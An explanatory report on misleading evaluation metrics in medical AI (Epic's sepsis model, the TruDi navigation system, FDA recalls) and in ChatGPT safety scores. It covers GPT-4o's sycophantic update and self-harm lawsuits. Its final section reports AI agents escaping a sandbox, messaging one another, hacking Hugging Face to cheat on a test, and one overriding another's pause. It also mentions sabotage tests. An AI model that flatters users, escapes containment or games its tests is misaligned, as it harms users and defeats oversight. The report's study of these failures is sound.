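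Epic defined the onset of sepsis as the moment a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics or laboratory tests. Its sepsis model also used antibiotics as an input. When a doctor suspects sepsis and orders antibiotics, the order can raise the score, and an evaluation may then count the high score as a correct prediction. Researchers call this label leakage because information about the answer has leaked into the model's inputs.

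In *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024) measured how much the timing affects the score. They evaluated the same model in three ways on 77,582 hospital stays at Michigan, 4.9% of them with sepsis.

| Predictions counted | AUC | Sensitivity | Positive predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|
| All, until the patient left hospital | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
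| Only those before the patient met the criteria for sepsis | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Only those before the criteria and before any sign of treatment | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

The last row is closest to what a hospital wants from an early warning. An AUC of 0.47 is slightly worse than guessing, and alerts were correct about as often as random picks would have been. Treatment or testing had begun before the patient met the criteria in 85% of the sepsis cases, so the difference between the last two rows affects most sepsis patients. Leakage may not explain the whole difference, since prediction is harder early in a stay, when less is known about the patient.

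Differences between Michigan's patients and those in the training data are another likely cause. Epic had built the model with data from three health organisations, which did not include Michigan. Michigan Medicine's *Epic sepsis model’s ability to predict depends on hospital factors* describes a later comparison of more than 800,000 encounters at nine hospitals, which also found that performance varied between hospitals.

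### Epic's reply

Epic objected that the Michigan researchers had chosen a low threshold, suited to a rapid response team that wants to check many patients, and had skipped the tuning that hospitals should do before using the model. A higher threshold would have produced fewer false alarms. Epic also said that in real use the model would probably have identified the 183 patients whom staff might have missed.

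The last point is fair, and some hospitals might accept 38 alerts for one such patient. The argument about the threshold is weaker. Michigan's threshold of 6 was within the range of 5 to 8 that Epic recommended. The model missed two-thirds of the cases at that threshold and would have missed more at a higher one. A higher threshold also could not have changed the AUC of 0.63, which does not depend on the threshold.

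### The revised model

In 2022, Epic released a second version that used a different statistical method and let each hospital adjust the model to its own past patients. The company reported an AUC of 0.83 to 0.86 at three sites. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) tested it during real use on 227,091 encounters in four health systems, setting the threshold at each site to give 60% sensitivity (*Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*).

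| Health system | AUC | Positive predictive value | Sepsis cases left out of the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| University of Michigan | 0.82 | 13% | 30% |
| Oregon Health & Science University | 0.85 | 26% | 15% |
| Emory Healthcare | 0.90 | 25% | 10% |
| MetroHealth | 0.92 | 20% | 20% |

This time the external results were close to Epic's. The new version performed better than the old one at every site, and its AUC remained between 0.80 and 0.90 when Wong and colleagues counted only predictions made before clinicians showed signs of suspecting sepsis. The label leakage that had undermined the original model was therefore no longer a major problem.

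The AUC remains a poor guide to the number of false alarms. MetroHealth had the highest AUC, but a smaller share of its alerts were correct than in Oregon, because sepsis was less than a third as common at MetroHealth. Staff at the four systems would have to respond to 21 to 35 alerts to catch one case of sepsis within the next 12 hours. The threshold that gave 60% sensitivity ranged from a score of 14 at Michigan to 37 at Emory, so a hospital that copied another's setting could get very different results.

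The last column of the table shows a coverage gap. Epic advises against using scores from the first hour of care if the patient has no blood count yet, so the researchers excluded patients who met the sepsis criteria in that hour without a blood count. At Michigan, these were 30% of all cases. The model gave a usable warning for 60% of the other cases, or 42% of all Michigan's sepsis patients. No model could have given much warning for patients who arrived already ill, but a hospital needs to know that the 60% excludes them.

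Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026), in *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, found that the same model can also get two scores depending on whether it is evaluated by patient or by prediction. They studied 31,951 stays at three hospitals in the Boston area, using the second version without local adjustment. When they took each patient's highest score, as most studies do, the AUC was 0.86. When they judged the scores hour by hour according to whether sepsis followed within eight hours, it was 0.62. The hourly evaluation produced 24 false alerts for every correct one, compared with six when they counted patients.

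They argue that the usual method overstates the model's accuracy. For patients with sepsis, it uses the highest score in the eight hours before onset and ignores earlier false alarms. Patients without sepsis also tend to go home much sooner, which leaves less time for a false alarm. Counting every prediction is also problematic, because the result depends on how far ahead the researchers look. In the four-system study, the AUC by prediction was 0.75 to 0.85 over 12 hours. This was a much smaller drop than in Boston, so the Boston figure may not apply elsewhere.

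Epic now has independent evidence for its model, which it cited in a 2026 statement quoted by the journalist Vaidya. Epic also said it advises customers to test and adjust such models locally. As of August 2025, 95 organisations with 731 hospitals used the model's second version, but more than 100 organisations still used the first.

### TruDi and the alleged goal of 80%

The TruDi Navigation System shows surgeons where their instruments are inside a patient's head during sinus operations. In 2021 its seller, Acclarent, then part of Johnson & Johnson, announced that TruDi would use machine learning. Reuters reported in *As AI enters the operating room, reports arise of botched surgeries* (February 2026) that the FDA had received eight reports about TruDi in the roughly three years before the change, seven of malfunctions and one of an injury. Afterwards it received at least 100 reports of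 malfunctions and adverse events. According to these reports, at least ten people were injured between late 2021 and November 2025, most of them allegedly after the system showed surgeons the wrong position for their instruments.

Two of the injured patients are suing in Texas. Erin Ralph had sinus surgery in June 2022 and Donna Fernihough in May 2023, both with the same surgeon, a paid consultant for Acclarent. Each suffered damage to a carotid artery, which supplies blood to the brain, and then a stroke. In her suit, Fernihough claims that the surgeon had warned Acclarent of unresolved problems, that the company lowered its safety standards to get the technology to market quickly, and that it set "as a goal only 80% accuracy for some of this new technology".

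The case is *alleged*. Reuters could not verify the claims or see the supporting material, which is under a protective order. Acclarent denies the allegations in both suits and says it distributed the system but did not design or make it. Integra LifeSciences, which bought Acclarent in 2024, says no credible evidence connects TruDi or its AI with any injury and that the FDA reports show only that surgeons were using TruDi when something went wrong.

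Integra is right that the reports cannot establish a cause. They often lack detail, and several may describe the same incident. The number of reports rose roughly ninefold, from fewer than three a year to about 25, but nobody has published the number of operations. If surgeons used TruDi nine times as often after 2021, the number of reports per operation did not change. Publicity can also lead hospitals to report problems they would once have ignored. The increase is still a good reason to investigate, and the company could help by releasing usage figures.

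FDA's *Class 2 Device Recall TruDi Navigation System* (2023) documents at least one real fault in TruDi's position display. In one version of the software, the displayed position of the tip of a curette, a scraping instrument, did not match its actual position. The notice warned of possible damage to the base of the skull and leaks of the fluid around the brain. The recall covered 141 units, and the notice gave the cause as a "Software Design Change" and did not mention AI. The lawsuits concern a different procedure, in which the surgeon widens the sinus opening with a balloon.

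The plaintiffs also have to show that the AI could have caused this kind of error. Acclarent described the machine learning as a tool that identifies parts of the patient's anatomy and calculates the shortest valid path between two points. Most of the reported injuries involve mistakes in tracking an instrument, which is a different task from planning a path. The AI may have affected both, but the public evidence does not show that it did.

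So far the courts have dealt mainly with access to evidence. Before suing, Ralph sought to question a representative of Acclarent under oath. According to Manatt's *AI Litigation Update*, the company offered a sworn statement on who supplied the AI and whether the FDA had approved its inclusion, but Ralph's side turned this down. A trial court allowed the questioning, but in June 2024 an appeals court told it to reverse that order (Walker, *In Re Acclarent, Inc. v. the State of Texas*, 2024). In February 2026, a federal judge in Fort Worth urged the parties in a suit over AI-guided surgery to settle a dispute about evidence themselves (Mealey's, *Parties In AI Surgery Error Suit Should Cure Discovery Dispute, Judge Warns*, 2026). The description fits Fernihough's case. None of these courts appears to have ruled on whether the AI contributed to the strokes.

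### What "80% accuracy" leaves unsaid

Even if Acclarent did set this goal, the number alone is not enough to tell whether the system was dangerous. It could refer to the share of anatomical structures the software labels correctly, the share of suggested paths a surgeon would accept, or the share of position readings within some distance of the truth. An error rate of one in five would be intolerable for instrument positions next to an artery, but might be merely annoying for suggested paths if the surgeon checks each one against a scan.

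The accuracy figure also depends on which step it measures. Suppose the software must label five structures in an operation and gets each one right 80% of the time, independently of the others. It will label all five correctly in only 0.8⁵, or 33%, of operations. If later checks catch most of the mistakes, however, far fewer than 20% of all labels will be errors that reach the patient.

Accuracy also does not measure how bad the errors are. A system that is within 2 millimetres of the true position 80% of the time could be off by 3 millimetres or by 20 in the remaining cases. Aviation uses hazard classes to rank failures by severity, but a single accuracy figure does not distinguish between small and large errors.

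At Michigan, Epic's original sepsis model classified 30,618 of the 38,455 stays correctly, counting both the sepsis cases it flagged and the patients without sepsis it didn't flag. Its accuracy was 80%, even though it missed two-thirds of the sepsis cases. A model that never raised an alert would have missed all of them and been 93% accurate.

### Recalls and missing clinical tests

The FDA does not require most AI devices to be tested on patients before they go on sale. Manufacturers usually obtain 510(k) clearance by showing that a device is similar to one already on the market, which may contain no AI. *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Lee, Kramer and colleagues, 2025) matched 950 cleared AI devices with the agency's recall records up to November 2024 and linked 60 of them to 182 recalls. Errors in diagnosis or measurement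 were involved in 109 of these. Of the 182 recalls, 43% came within a year of clearance, about twice the share for 510(k) devices in general.

Nearly 97% of the AI devices had no recall in their first year, so the 43% figure is not the share of devices that failed in that time. The study counted a recall once for each device it affected, so one underlying problem could appear several times. Many of the devices were new, and any later recalls had not happened yet, which makes early recalls look more common. A spokesperson for the US health department told Healthcare Brew (2025) that it could not confirm the study's numbers.

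Lee and colleagues found that the odds of a recall were 2.8 times as high for devices with no reported clinical validation as for those with it, after adjusting for company type, medical specialty and period of clearance. The plausible range was 1.6 to 4.7, so chance alone is an unlikely explanation. *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Ren and Caiani, 2026), which covered 903 devices, also found more recalls among those with missing information on clinical studies.

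Neither study proves that testing prevents recalls, since careful companies may both test more and make better devices. Lee and colleagues suggest requiring prospective tests, which follow new patients as they receive care, but their data give only limited support for preferring these to tests on old records. Recalled devices that had been tested prospectively averaged 2.0 recalls each, compared with 1.9 for those tested on old records and 3.4 for those with no reported validation. Epic's first model had also been tested on old records. A stronger reason for prospective testing is that it can expose problems such as alerts that arrive after the doctor has already acted.

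The FDA has lost some of the staff who looked for such problems. By early 2025, one unit had about 40 AI scientists, who tried to make the devices' models fail and checked whether their performance declined over time. Current and former employees told Reuters that about 15 of these scientists then left or lost their jobs in the Trump administration's cost-cutting. A second unit, which wrote policy for digital devices, lost about a third of its roughly 30 people. Two former employees said some reviewers' workloads had nearly doubled. The health department says it applies the same rigorous standards to AI as to other devices and is still recruiting specialists. By the time of the Reuters report, the FDA had authorised at least 1,357 devices that use AI, twice the total at the end of 2022.

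## 2024–2026: ChatGPT's safety scores and harm to users

OpenAI scores its chatbot models on how often they avoid harmful replies. GPT-4o, ChatGPT's default model until August 2025, got a perfect score on self-harm. Adam Raine, a 16-year-old, died by suicide in April 2025 after talking to ChatGPT about it for months. His parents are suing OpenAI. Two weeks after his death, the company released an update to GPT-4o that had done well in trials. It withdrew the update within days because the model flattered users and validated their doubts and anger.

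### Two tests of replies about self-harm

OpenAI reported on GPT-4o's safety tests in the *GPT-4o System Card*, published in August 2024, almost three months after the model's launch. GPT-4o scored 1.0 for avoiding unsafe content about self-harm. The score is the share of test replies that do not break OpenAI's content policy. A model that refused every request would also score 1.0, so OpenAI separately measured how often GPT-4o avoided refusing harmless requests, and it scored 0.81 across all topics.

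A year later, OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) compared GPT-4o with three newer models on two tests. The older test uses fairly straightforward requests for forbidden content. The newer one, Production Benchmarks, uses more realistic conversations in which the problem is harder to spot. Most run over several exchanges. The newer test also has separate categories for users who say they intend to harm themselves and those who ask for instructions. Another AI model grades the replies in both tests.

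| Model | Older test, self-harm | Newer test, intent | Newer test, instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 1.000 | 0.849 | 0.735 |
| o4-mini | 1.000 | 0.862 | 0.901 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 0.995 | 0.950 | 0.910 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 0.984 | 0.893 | 0.899 |

A score of 0.735 means GPT-4o broke the policy in 26.5% of the test conversations in that category. The failure rate in everyday use was certainly much lower, because OpenAI built the newer test around situations its models were handling badly.

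The change in the models' order is more revealing than the size of the drop. GPT-4o tied for first on the older test but came last in both categories of the newer one, behind even gpt-oss-20b, the smallest model, which had come last on the older test. A perfect score on the older test therefore did not distinguish a model with serious weaknesses from a better one. OpenAI had reached a similar conclusion, writing that its recent models scored so close to the maximum that the older test no longer gave a useful signal, and that it would soon stop publishing the results.

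OpenAI did not have the 0.735 score when it launched GPT-4o, because the newer test did not exist yet. OpenAI also made the test conversations longer and harder at the same time, so it is unclear how much of the drop is due to length. OpenAI updated GPT-4o several times after the launch, so the August 2025 scores may not exactly describe the model as it was in any earlier month.

### What OpenAI checked before the launch

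Under its Preparedness Framework, OpenAI rated GPT-4o's risk in four areas: cyberattacks, biological and other weapons, persuasion, and the ability to act autonomously. A "high" rating in any of them would have stopped the release until safeguards lowered it to "medium". GPT-4o was rated medium for persuasion and low for the rest, so it met this target. None of the four areas covered possible harm to lonely or suicidal people who talk to the model every day.

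Other safety tests could also block a release. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), these mostly concerned direct harm by malicious users, although the company also tested answers to questions about suicide and health. Unlike a malicious user, who usually asks for something forbidden, someone in distress may use the chatbot for weeks without doing so, and the danger may come from how the chatbot responds over that time.

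The system card shows that OpenAI knew about part of this coverage gap. Some early testers used language that suggested a bond with the model, such as "This is our last day together." OpenAI thought these cases looked harmless but called for research on how such effects develop over longer periods. More than 100 outside testers also tried to provoke bad behaviour, including on self-harm, and many of them used conversations of several turns. But they focused on the new voice features, and the card gives no self-harm score for long conversations.

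### The Raine case

Adam Raine, a high-school student in California, began using ChatGPT regularly for schoolwork in September 2024. His parents sued OpenAI on 26 August 2025. The *First Amended Complaint*, by their lawyers at Edelson PC, alleges that his use grew from under an hour a day in December to nearly four hours by March. It also alleges that ChatGPT gave him information about suicide methods, discouraged him from letting his family see a warning sign, and offered to help him write a suicide note.

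The plaintiffs cite the two self-harm scores as evidence in their complaint. They infer from OpenAI's system card for GPT-5, the successor to GPT-4o, that the company had tested GPT-4o almost entirely with single prompts, and they say this created an "illusion of perfect safety scores". The inference is plausible for the published score, since OpenAI describes the newer test as far more conversational than the older one. But the plaintiffs overlook the outside testers, who held longer conversations with GPT-4o. They also have not shown that OpenAI chose the older test to hide anything.

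The complaint also alleges that until May 2024, OpenAI required ChatGPT to refuse to discuss self-harm, and then told it to give users space to feel heard, point them to help, and not "change or quit the conversation". The complaint attributes this change to a desire for engagement. The change also has a reasonable argument behind it, because a flat refusal may leave someone in distress feeling rejected. Either way, self-harm scores from before and after the change may not be comparable.

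On the day the Raines sued, OpenAI acknowledged a weakness that the older test could not have revealed. In a post quoted in the complaint, it wrote that its safeguards work better in short exchanges, and that in long ones "parts of the model's safety training may degrade". For example, ChatGPT might give a suicide hotline number when a user first mentions suicide, but break its rules in an answer many messages later. The US Government Accountability Office, which investigates for Congress, likewise found in 2026 that chatbots' first refusals did not predict their behavior later in a conversation.

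OpenAI said it had learned of the weakness "over time". The Raines' lawyers take this to mean that the company kept ChatGPT on the market while concealing a known danger. OpenAI did not say in the post when it found out, or whether it knew before Adam's death.

OpenAI denies that ChatGPT caused the death. In its November 2025 answer to the lawsuit, it said that Adam had suicidal thoughts for years before he used ChatGPT, that the chatbot urged him to seek help more than 100 times, and that he broke its terms of use. The complaint itself quotes Adam as saying he had been suicidal since he was about 11. *What OpenAI Did When ChatGPT Users Lost Touch With Reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a New York Times investigation, also reports that ChatGPT periodically suggested a crisis line.

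These facts matter to the question of cause, which is for the court to decide. They are a weaker defence of the safeguards, because OpenAI's post describes this same pattern, in which a chatbot gives good advice many times and then gives dangerous advice. Most of the replies might pass a test that graded each one separately. GPT-4o's perfect score is documented, but the claim that ChatGPT contributed to Adam's death is still an allegation.

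### Lawsuits up to December 2026

By December 2026, at least nine US states, the Canadian province of British Columbia and dozens of private plaintiffs had sued OpenAI over ChatGPT. Florida was the first state to sue, in June. Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia followed on 14 October. They argue that OpenAI designed ChatGPT to be agreeable to win users' trust, and that the chatbot then reinforced delusions, gave dangerous medical advice and helped users plan violence, according to *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026). Fortune's *States sue OpenAI, saying it gives life to 'cyberhacking agents'* (2026) reports that the suits also concern AI agents that can hack.

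The states are relying on consumer protection law, as they did in a case that won $942 million from Meta. Under this approach, OpenAI's public statements about ChatGPT's safety matter as well as what the chatbot did to a particular person. OpenAI replied that no system can be perfect and pointed to its protections for teenagers (Stanciuc, 2026, *‘OpenAI is hurting kids’*). In August 2026, the company had introduced ChatGPT for Teens, which has stricter safeguards and parental controls.

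Several of the recent private suits also concern deaths. CBS News' *She confided in ChatGPT the night of her suicide* describes a mother's claim that the chatbot's design led to her daughter's suicide. Tech Justice Law (2026), a group representing plaintiffs, announced three suits on 16 October, one over the death of a 15-year-old. Later that month, the parents of a woman with epilepsy sued OpenAI over ChatGPT's advice on reducing her medication. Law360's *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT* reports their claim that the chatbot was in effect practising medicine without a licence.

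The number of lawsuits is a poor measure of how dangerous ChatGPT is. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) points out that the eight October suits are not independent findings, because the states share lawyers and large parts of the complaints are identical. ChatGPT had about 800 million weekly users by late 2025, and some people in a group that large will die by suicide whatever the chatbot does. To show that ChatGPT raised the risk, someone would have to compare the number of deaths among users with the number expected without ChatGPT.

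The conversations are better evidence because they show what the chatbot told people in a crisis. Hill and Valentino-DeVries found nearly 50 cases of people who had a mental health crisis while talking to ChatGPT. Nine went to hospital and three died. These cases cannot give a rate either, but they show that the failures went beyond one family's account.

### The update of April 2025

OpenAI regularly updates the models in ChatGPT. After a model's basic training, OpenAI has it write replies, rates them using several *reward signals*, and adjusts the model so that highly rated replies become more likely. The signals cover qualities such as correctness, helpfulness and safety. For the April update, OpenAI added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of ChatGPT's replies.

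This signal is useful, since a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. But people also tend to approve of replies that agree with them. The effect depends on how much weight the signal gets. Suppose an honest reply scores 0.8 for quality and 0.5 for user approval, while a flattering one scores 0.5 and 0.9. If approval counts for 10% of the total, the honest reply scores higher, 0.77 to 0.54. If it counts for half, the flattering reply scores higher, 0.70 to 0.65, and training pushes the model towards flattery.

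OpenAI believes something like this happened. The update also included changes to the chatbot's memory and more recent data, and each change had looked beneficial by itself. Together, they seem to have weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting *sycophancy*, the tendency to please users at the expense of honesty.

Engineers had produced many versions of the update. Those with the best scores for intelligence and safety went into an A/B test, which compares the behaviour of users given a new version with that of other users. Four employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that users preferred the replies of one version, known inside the company as HH, and were more likely to come back every day. The offline evaluations, which OpenAI runs on fixed sets of prompts without real users, also generally looked good.

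The last check was a "vibe check", in which experienced staff talk to the model and judge how it behaves. Some of them said that it "felt" slightly off. OpenAI says that nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy during this testing and that some testers were more worried about the tone and style. But employees told the New York Times that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone found HH too eager to validate users and opened a chat channel to discuss its sycophancy. Both accounts could be true if the discussion took place outside the formal test, but the employees describe a much more specific warning.

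OpenAI then had to choose between good numbers and the impressions of a few experts. It launched the update because trial users had responded well, and finished the rollout on Friday, 25 April. Many users immediately complained about ChatGPT's absurd praise. By Sunday the company had decided to withdraw the update. That night it changed the hidden instructions that accompany each conversation, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

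The restored version, from late March, also had the problem. It was one of the "last couple of" updates that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had said made ChatGPT too sycophantic. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that OpenAI kept this version to preserve its improvements in mathematics, science and coding. Adam Raine died on 11 April, before the April update, HH, reached most users, so HH cannot explain his death. The March version was ChatGPT's default when he died, but it is not known whether its sycophancy played any part.

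### Why user approval could not count against flattery

HH's success in the A/B test should have made OpenAI slightly more worried about flattery, because a sycophantic model was probably more likely to win than an honest one. Suppose that one version in five is too flattering, that a flattering version wins an A/B test 60% of the time, and that any other version wins 30% of the time. Out of 100 versions, 12 flattering ones and 24 others would win. A winner would then have a one in three chance of being too flattering, up from one in five before the test.

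Training had made the problem worse because the update trained the model on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, the same kind of ratings that OpenAI's A/B tests measured, among other things. OpenAI was therefore partly testing whether the model had learned to get approval. This is an example of Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure becomes less reliable once people optimise for it.

The daily return rate, the other figure on which HH did well, has a similar weakness. A person may come back because ChatGPT is useful or because they have become dependent on it. OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) had studied 981 people who used ChatGPT for a month and found that the heaviest users had the worst mental and social outcomes on average. This does not prove that heavy use is harmful, since unhappy people may use ChatGPT more, but it makes frequent use a questionable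 sign of a healthy product.

OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, its first statement after the rollback, blamed too much emphasis on short-term feedback and promised to give more weight to long-term satisfaction. That might help with users who enjoy praise at first but later find it irritating, as many did within a weekend. It would do less for those who become attached to a flattering chatbot and remain satisfied with it. When OpenAI replaced GPT‑4o with the less validating GPT‑5 in August, some users complained that it felt like losing a friend.

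A direct test for sycophancy, such as describing a bad plan and checking whether the model says it is bad, would have been better evidence. Anthropic, a competitor, had developed such a test in 2022. OpenAI's published rules for its models already discouraged sycophancy, but its launch process did not include a test for it. The experts' impressions were therefore the only evidence that a sycophantic model was likely to fail. OpenAI later called its decision to launch "the wrong call" and said that it should have paid closer attention to those impressions.

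### OpenAI's promises and its later system cards

On 2 May 2025, OpenAI promised to change its launch process. The table compares its main promises with what it has published since.

| Promise | Published evidence |
|---|---|
| Test for sycophancy before launch | The GPT-5 card of August 2025 included a sycophancy test. The cards for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.3 Instant give no score for it |
| Let problems with behaviour block a launch, even if other results are good | Tests for mental health and emotional reliance joined the safety review by November 2025. The GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.3 Instant cards state no pass mark |
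| Improve A/B tests | The GPT-5.1 card reports on harmful replies during A/B tests, with wide margins of error |
| Give more weight to hands-on testing and let volunteers try some models early | The GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.3 Instant cards do not mention either |
| Explain known limitations | The same two cards list the areas in which the new model did worse |

The early trials with volunteers would be a form of staged release, in which a product reaches a few people before everyone else. OpenAI may have run such trials, and may also test for sycophancy, without reporting either in a system card.

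OpenAI introduced the first new tests after it had released GPT-5. *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) describes one for conversations in which users show signs of delusions, psychosis or mania, and another for unhealthy attachment to ChatGPT. OpenAI ran both on the 15 August version of the default model, which was already in use, and on an update released on 3 October.

| Test | August version | October version |
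|---|---|---|
| Mental health | 0.273 | 0.926 |
| Emotional reliance | 0.507 | 0.976 |
| Self-harm, intent | 0.874 | 0.933 |
| Self-harm, instructions | 0.805 | 0.890 |

More than 170 mental health experts helped with the October update. The improvement is large, but the first two rows probably exaggerate it. OpenAI chose test cases that its existing models were handling badly, so the August version was bound to score poorly. On the mental health test, the share of unsafe replies fell by 90%, from 72.7% to 7.4%, but OpenAI estimated that unsatisfactory replies fell by 65% to 80% overall.

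Scores from different cards are also hard to compare because the tests keep changing. OpenAI's *GPT-5.1 Instant and GPT-5.1 Thinking System Card Addendum* (2025), published two weeks later, lists the same August version's score for emotional reliance as 0.688 instead of 0.507.

That card was the first test of the promise that behaviour could block a launch. GPT-5.1 Instant scored 0.883 for mental health, down from 0.944 for the October version, and 0.945 for emotional reliance, down from 0.986. OpenAI released it anyway and said it would keep investigating. During A/B tests, it had also measured how often the model gave harmful replies to real users in sensitive conversations. The results suggested that the model did worse on emotional reliance and slightly better on mental health, but both findings were uncertain because such replies are very rare and the tests were small.

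A small trial is a good way to find out which version people like, because every participant provides evidence. But it gives little information about the few people who may be seriously harmed. Deaths caused by self-driving cars are similarly hard to measure in small trials.

OpenAI's *GPT-5.3 Instant System Card* (2026) describes a more realistic test. Earlier tests graded the last reply in a fixed conversation. In the new one, a simulated user responds to whatever the model writes, so the conversation can gradually go wrong, and the grader checks every reply. GPT-5.3 Instant did worse than its predecessor on self-harm in both kinds of test, scoring 0.911 compared with 0.920 on the new one and 0.895 compared with 0.923 on the fixed one. OpenAI released the model after finding no increase in harmful replies about self-harm in trials with real users.

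The score of 0.911 is the share of messages that are acceptable, and it doesn't measure how the bad ones are distributed across conversations. In 100 conversations with ten replies each, a score of 0.911 means that 89 of the 1,000 replies break the rules. Those 89 replies could fall in as few as nine conversations or as many as 89. For someone at risk, the share of conversations with at least one dangerous reply probably matters more.

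OpenAI has also started to estimate how often a new model would fail in ordinary use. For its *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026), OpenAI took a representative sample of real conversations, removed identifying details, and had the new model rewrite the last reply. It estimated, for example, that 99.9534% of replies would comply with its harassment policy, which leaves about 466 violations per million replies before other safeguards act. This test is much closer to real use than a set of difficult cases, but it covers only one reply per conversation, and OpenAI uses it mainly to detect large changes for the worse. The simulated conversations are less typical but can show how a model behaves as a crisis develops.

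In independent tests in October 2025, the non-profit Common Sense Media and psychiatrists at Stanford University found that GPT-5 recognised mental health problems better than GPT-4o, but could not pick up harmful patterns over many exchanges. OpenAI said it had made its safeguards more reliable in long conversations. In its September 2026 safety overview of GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI reports that the model responds more safely than its predecessor in severe cases where the danger is clear only from context.

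The commercial pressure behind the April launch has continued. In October 2025, the head of ChatGPT told employees that the safer version was not connecting with users and that the company faced its greatest competitive pressure so far, according to Hill and Valentino-DeVries. An accompanying memo set a goal of increasing daily users by 5% before the end of the year.

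## 2025–2026: AI agents that do well in tests and misbehave outside them

An AI agent is a model that carries out a task by itself, for example by running commands, editing files and using websites. It can therefore do harm through its actions as well as through what it writes, which is how a chatbot such as GPT-4o does harm. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of another company, Hugging Face. OpenAI had no metric for that behaviour, so a misleading metric was not involved. Two other cases that year did involve misleading metrics. During a training run at Google, one measure of cheating improved while hidden cheating grew. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 scored well on a test of its restraint, although it often identifies its situation as a possible test.

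### How a developer decides that an agent may be used

Developers consider what a model can do, how often it misbehaves in staged situations, and how likely serious harm seems overall.

A *capability threshold* is a level of ability at which a developer's own policy calls for stronger safeguards. Anthropic has thresholds for developing biological and chemical weapons and for automating AI research, and it updated both in 2026 (Anthropic, *Risk Report*, 2026). To check Mythos 5.2 against the biological threshold, Anthropic had teams of experts use it to work on difficult problems. Graders estimated that the work would take 15 working days to repeat without the model, compared with 8.4 days in the same estimate for an earlier model, but they rated no team's plan above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. Anthropic decided that the model had not reached its second biological threshold. In *Fable and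 Mythos 5.2*, the blogger Mowshowitz (2026) agreed, but asked what higher number would have changed the decision.

The evaluation group METR (2026) thought it unlikely that Mythos 5.2 could fully automate AI research, but was uncertain. METR took no payment, but it relied partly on information from Anthropic, which could edit the summary before METR approved it. Mowshowitz disputed Anthropic's decision that the model stayed below the relevant threshold, citing a separate METR estimate that AI was making research at Anthropic about 1.9 times as fast.

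Thresholds measure ability, and a very able model may still behave well, so testers also create situations in which a model could misbehave and count how often it does. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) describes tests by the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) in which a model works as a research assistant in a simulated AI company and has chances to sabotage safety research. In similar tests, AISI found that Anthropic's Mythos Preview continued sabotage about twice as often as the older Opus 4.6. AISI warned that it had tried only a limited number of scenarios.

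The overall risk rating combines such results with other evidence. In its August 2026 report, Anthropic bases its safety case on eight claims, including that its models are unlikely to have strong hidden abilities and that its safeguards would probably stop a misaligned model from causing a catastrophe. The rating is a phrase such as "low", not a calculated probability. Mowshowitz describes the process as collecting a lot of data and then making a judgement, usually a good one. Google DeepMind acknowledges a similar difficulty in its Gemini 3 Pro report, calling its estimates of harm from weapons "highly uncertain" because there is so little historical data.

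### The Hugging Face incident

Hugging Face hosts AI models and datasets for other developers. In early July 2026, OpenAI was running several models on ExploitGym, a very hard test of their ability to exploit software flaws. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), each agent was meant to work in a *sandbox*, an isolated environment without internet access. The model mainly responsible for the incident was a research model that OpenAI did not intend to release.

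The agents found flaws in a shared internal service, used it to leave one another messages, and reached the internet. Some then searched other companies' systems for solutions to their test problems. Within days they broke into Hugging Face, where they ran code on dozens of servers and obtained a limited amount of private data. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July. OpenAI's security monitoring raised an alarm about the company's systems on 19 July, and OpenAI connected the two events the next day.

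There had been earlier signs. In late May, an OpenAI team saw an agent exchanging messages and using the internet without permission. In early July the agents' activity caused the shared service to fail, and engineers rebuilt it. The leaders responsible for the repair did not know about the messages, so the tests resumed.

The agents were trying to pass the test. The 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks that no OpenAI model had ever solved made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed in their messages. Many agents had already found the required answer by cheating, but they believed that the grading program also checked how they had got it. They kept attacking Hugging Face for days to satisfy this check. OpenAI's version of the program had no such check, so a stolen answer would have earned the same score as a real solution.

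### A missing metric

OpenAI does not say in its account that the research model had to reach a safety score before employees could run it on ExploitGym. The nearest thing to a criterion met beforehand was the sandbox's good result in the company's tests. But the agents combined several previously unknown flaws, so the tests did not cover the attack they made.

OpenAI's other protections did not apply to this evaluation. OpenAI had left out the built-in instructions and the programs that review risky actions, both of which are in place when customers use its models. Its monitors, which read a model's written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour, covered many training runs and most internal use of coding agents, but not these tests. After the incident, OpenAI created its first test of how likely a model is to attack the computer systems around it during ExploitGym.

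OpenAI had not set a metric or target for this behaviour. The labels *documented*, *alleged* and *not met* all assume a target, so none of them applies.

A good score for the finished product would not have shown how the model behaves when researchers run it without the product's protections. With the new test, OpenAI found that ChatGPT's usual instructions and software could make a model more than 100 times less likely to attack the surrounding systems. At that ratio, a model that did so in 10% of runs without them would do so in less than 0.1% of runs inside ChatGPT. The lower figure might justify a release, but it would greatly understate the risk when researchers run the model without those protections.

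Testing one agent at a time could also have missed the problem. One agent stopped because it recognised that running code on Hugging Face's servers was unauthorised. Another agent then posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, and the first treated this as permission and continued. If testers had watched that agent on its own, they might have recorded the pause as good behaviour.

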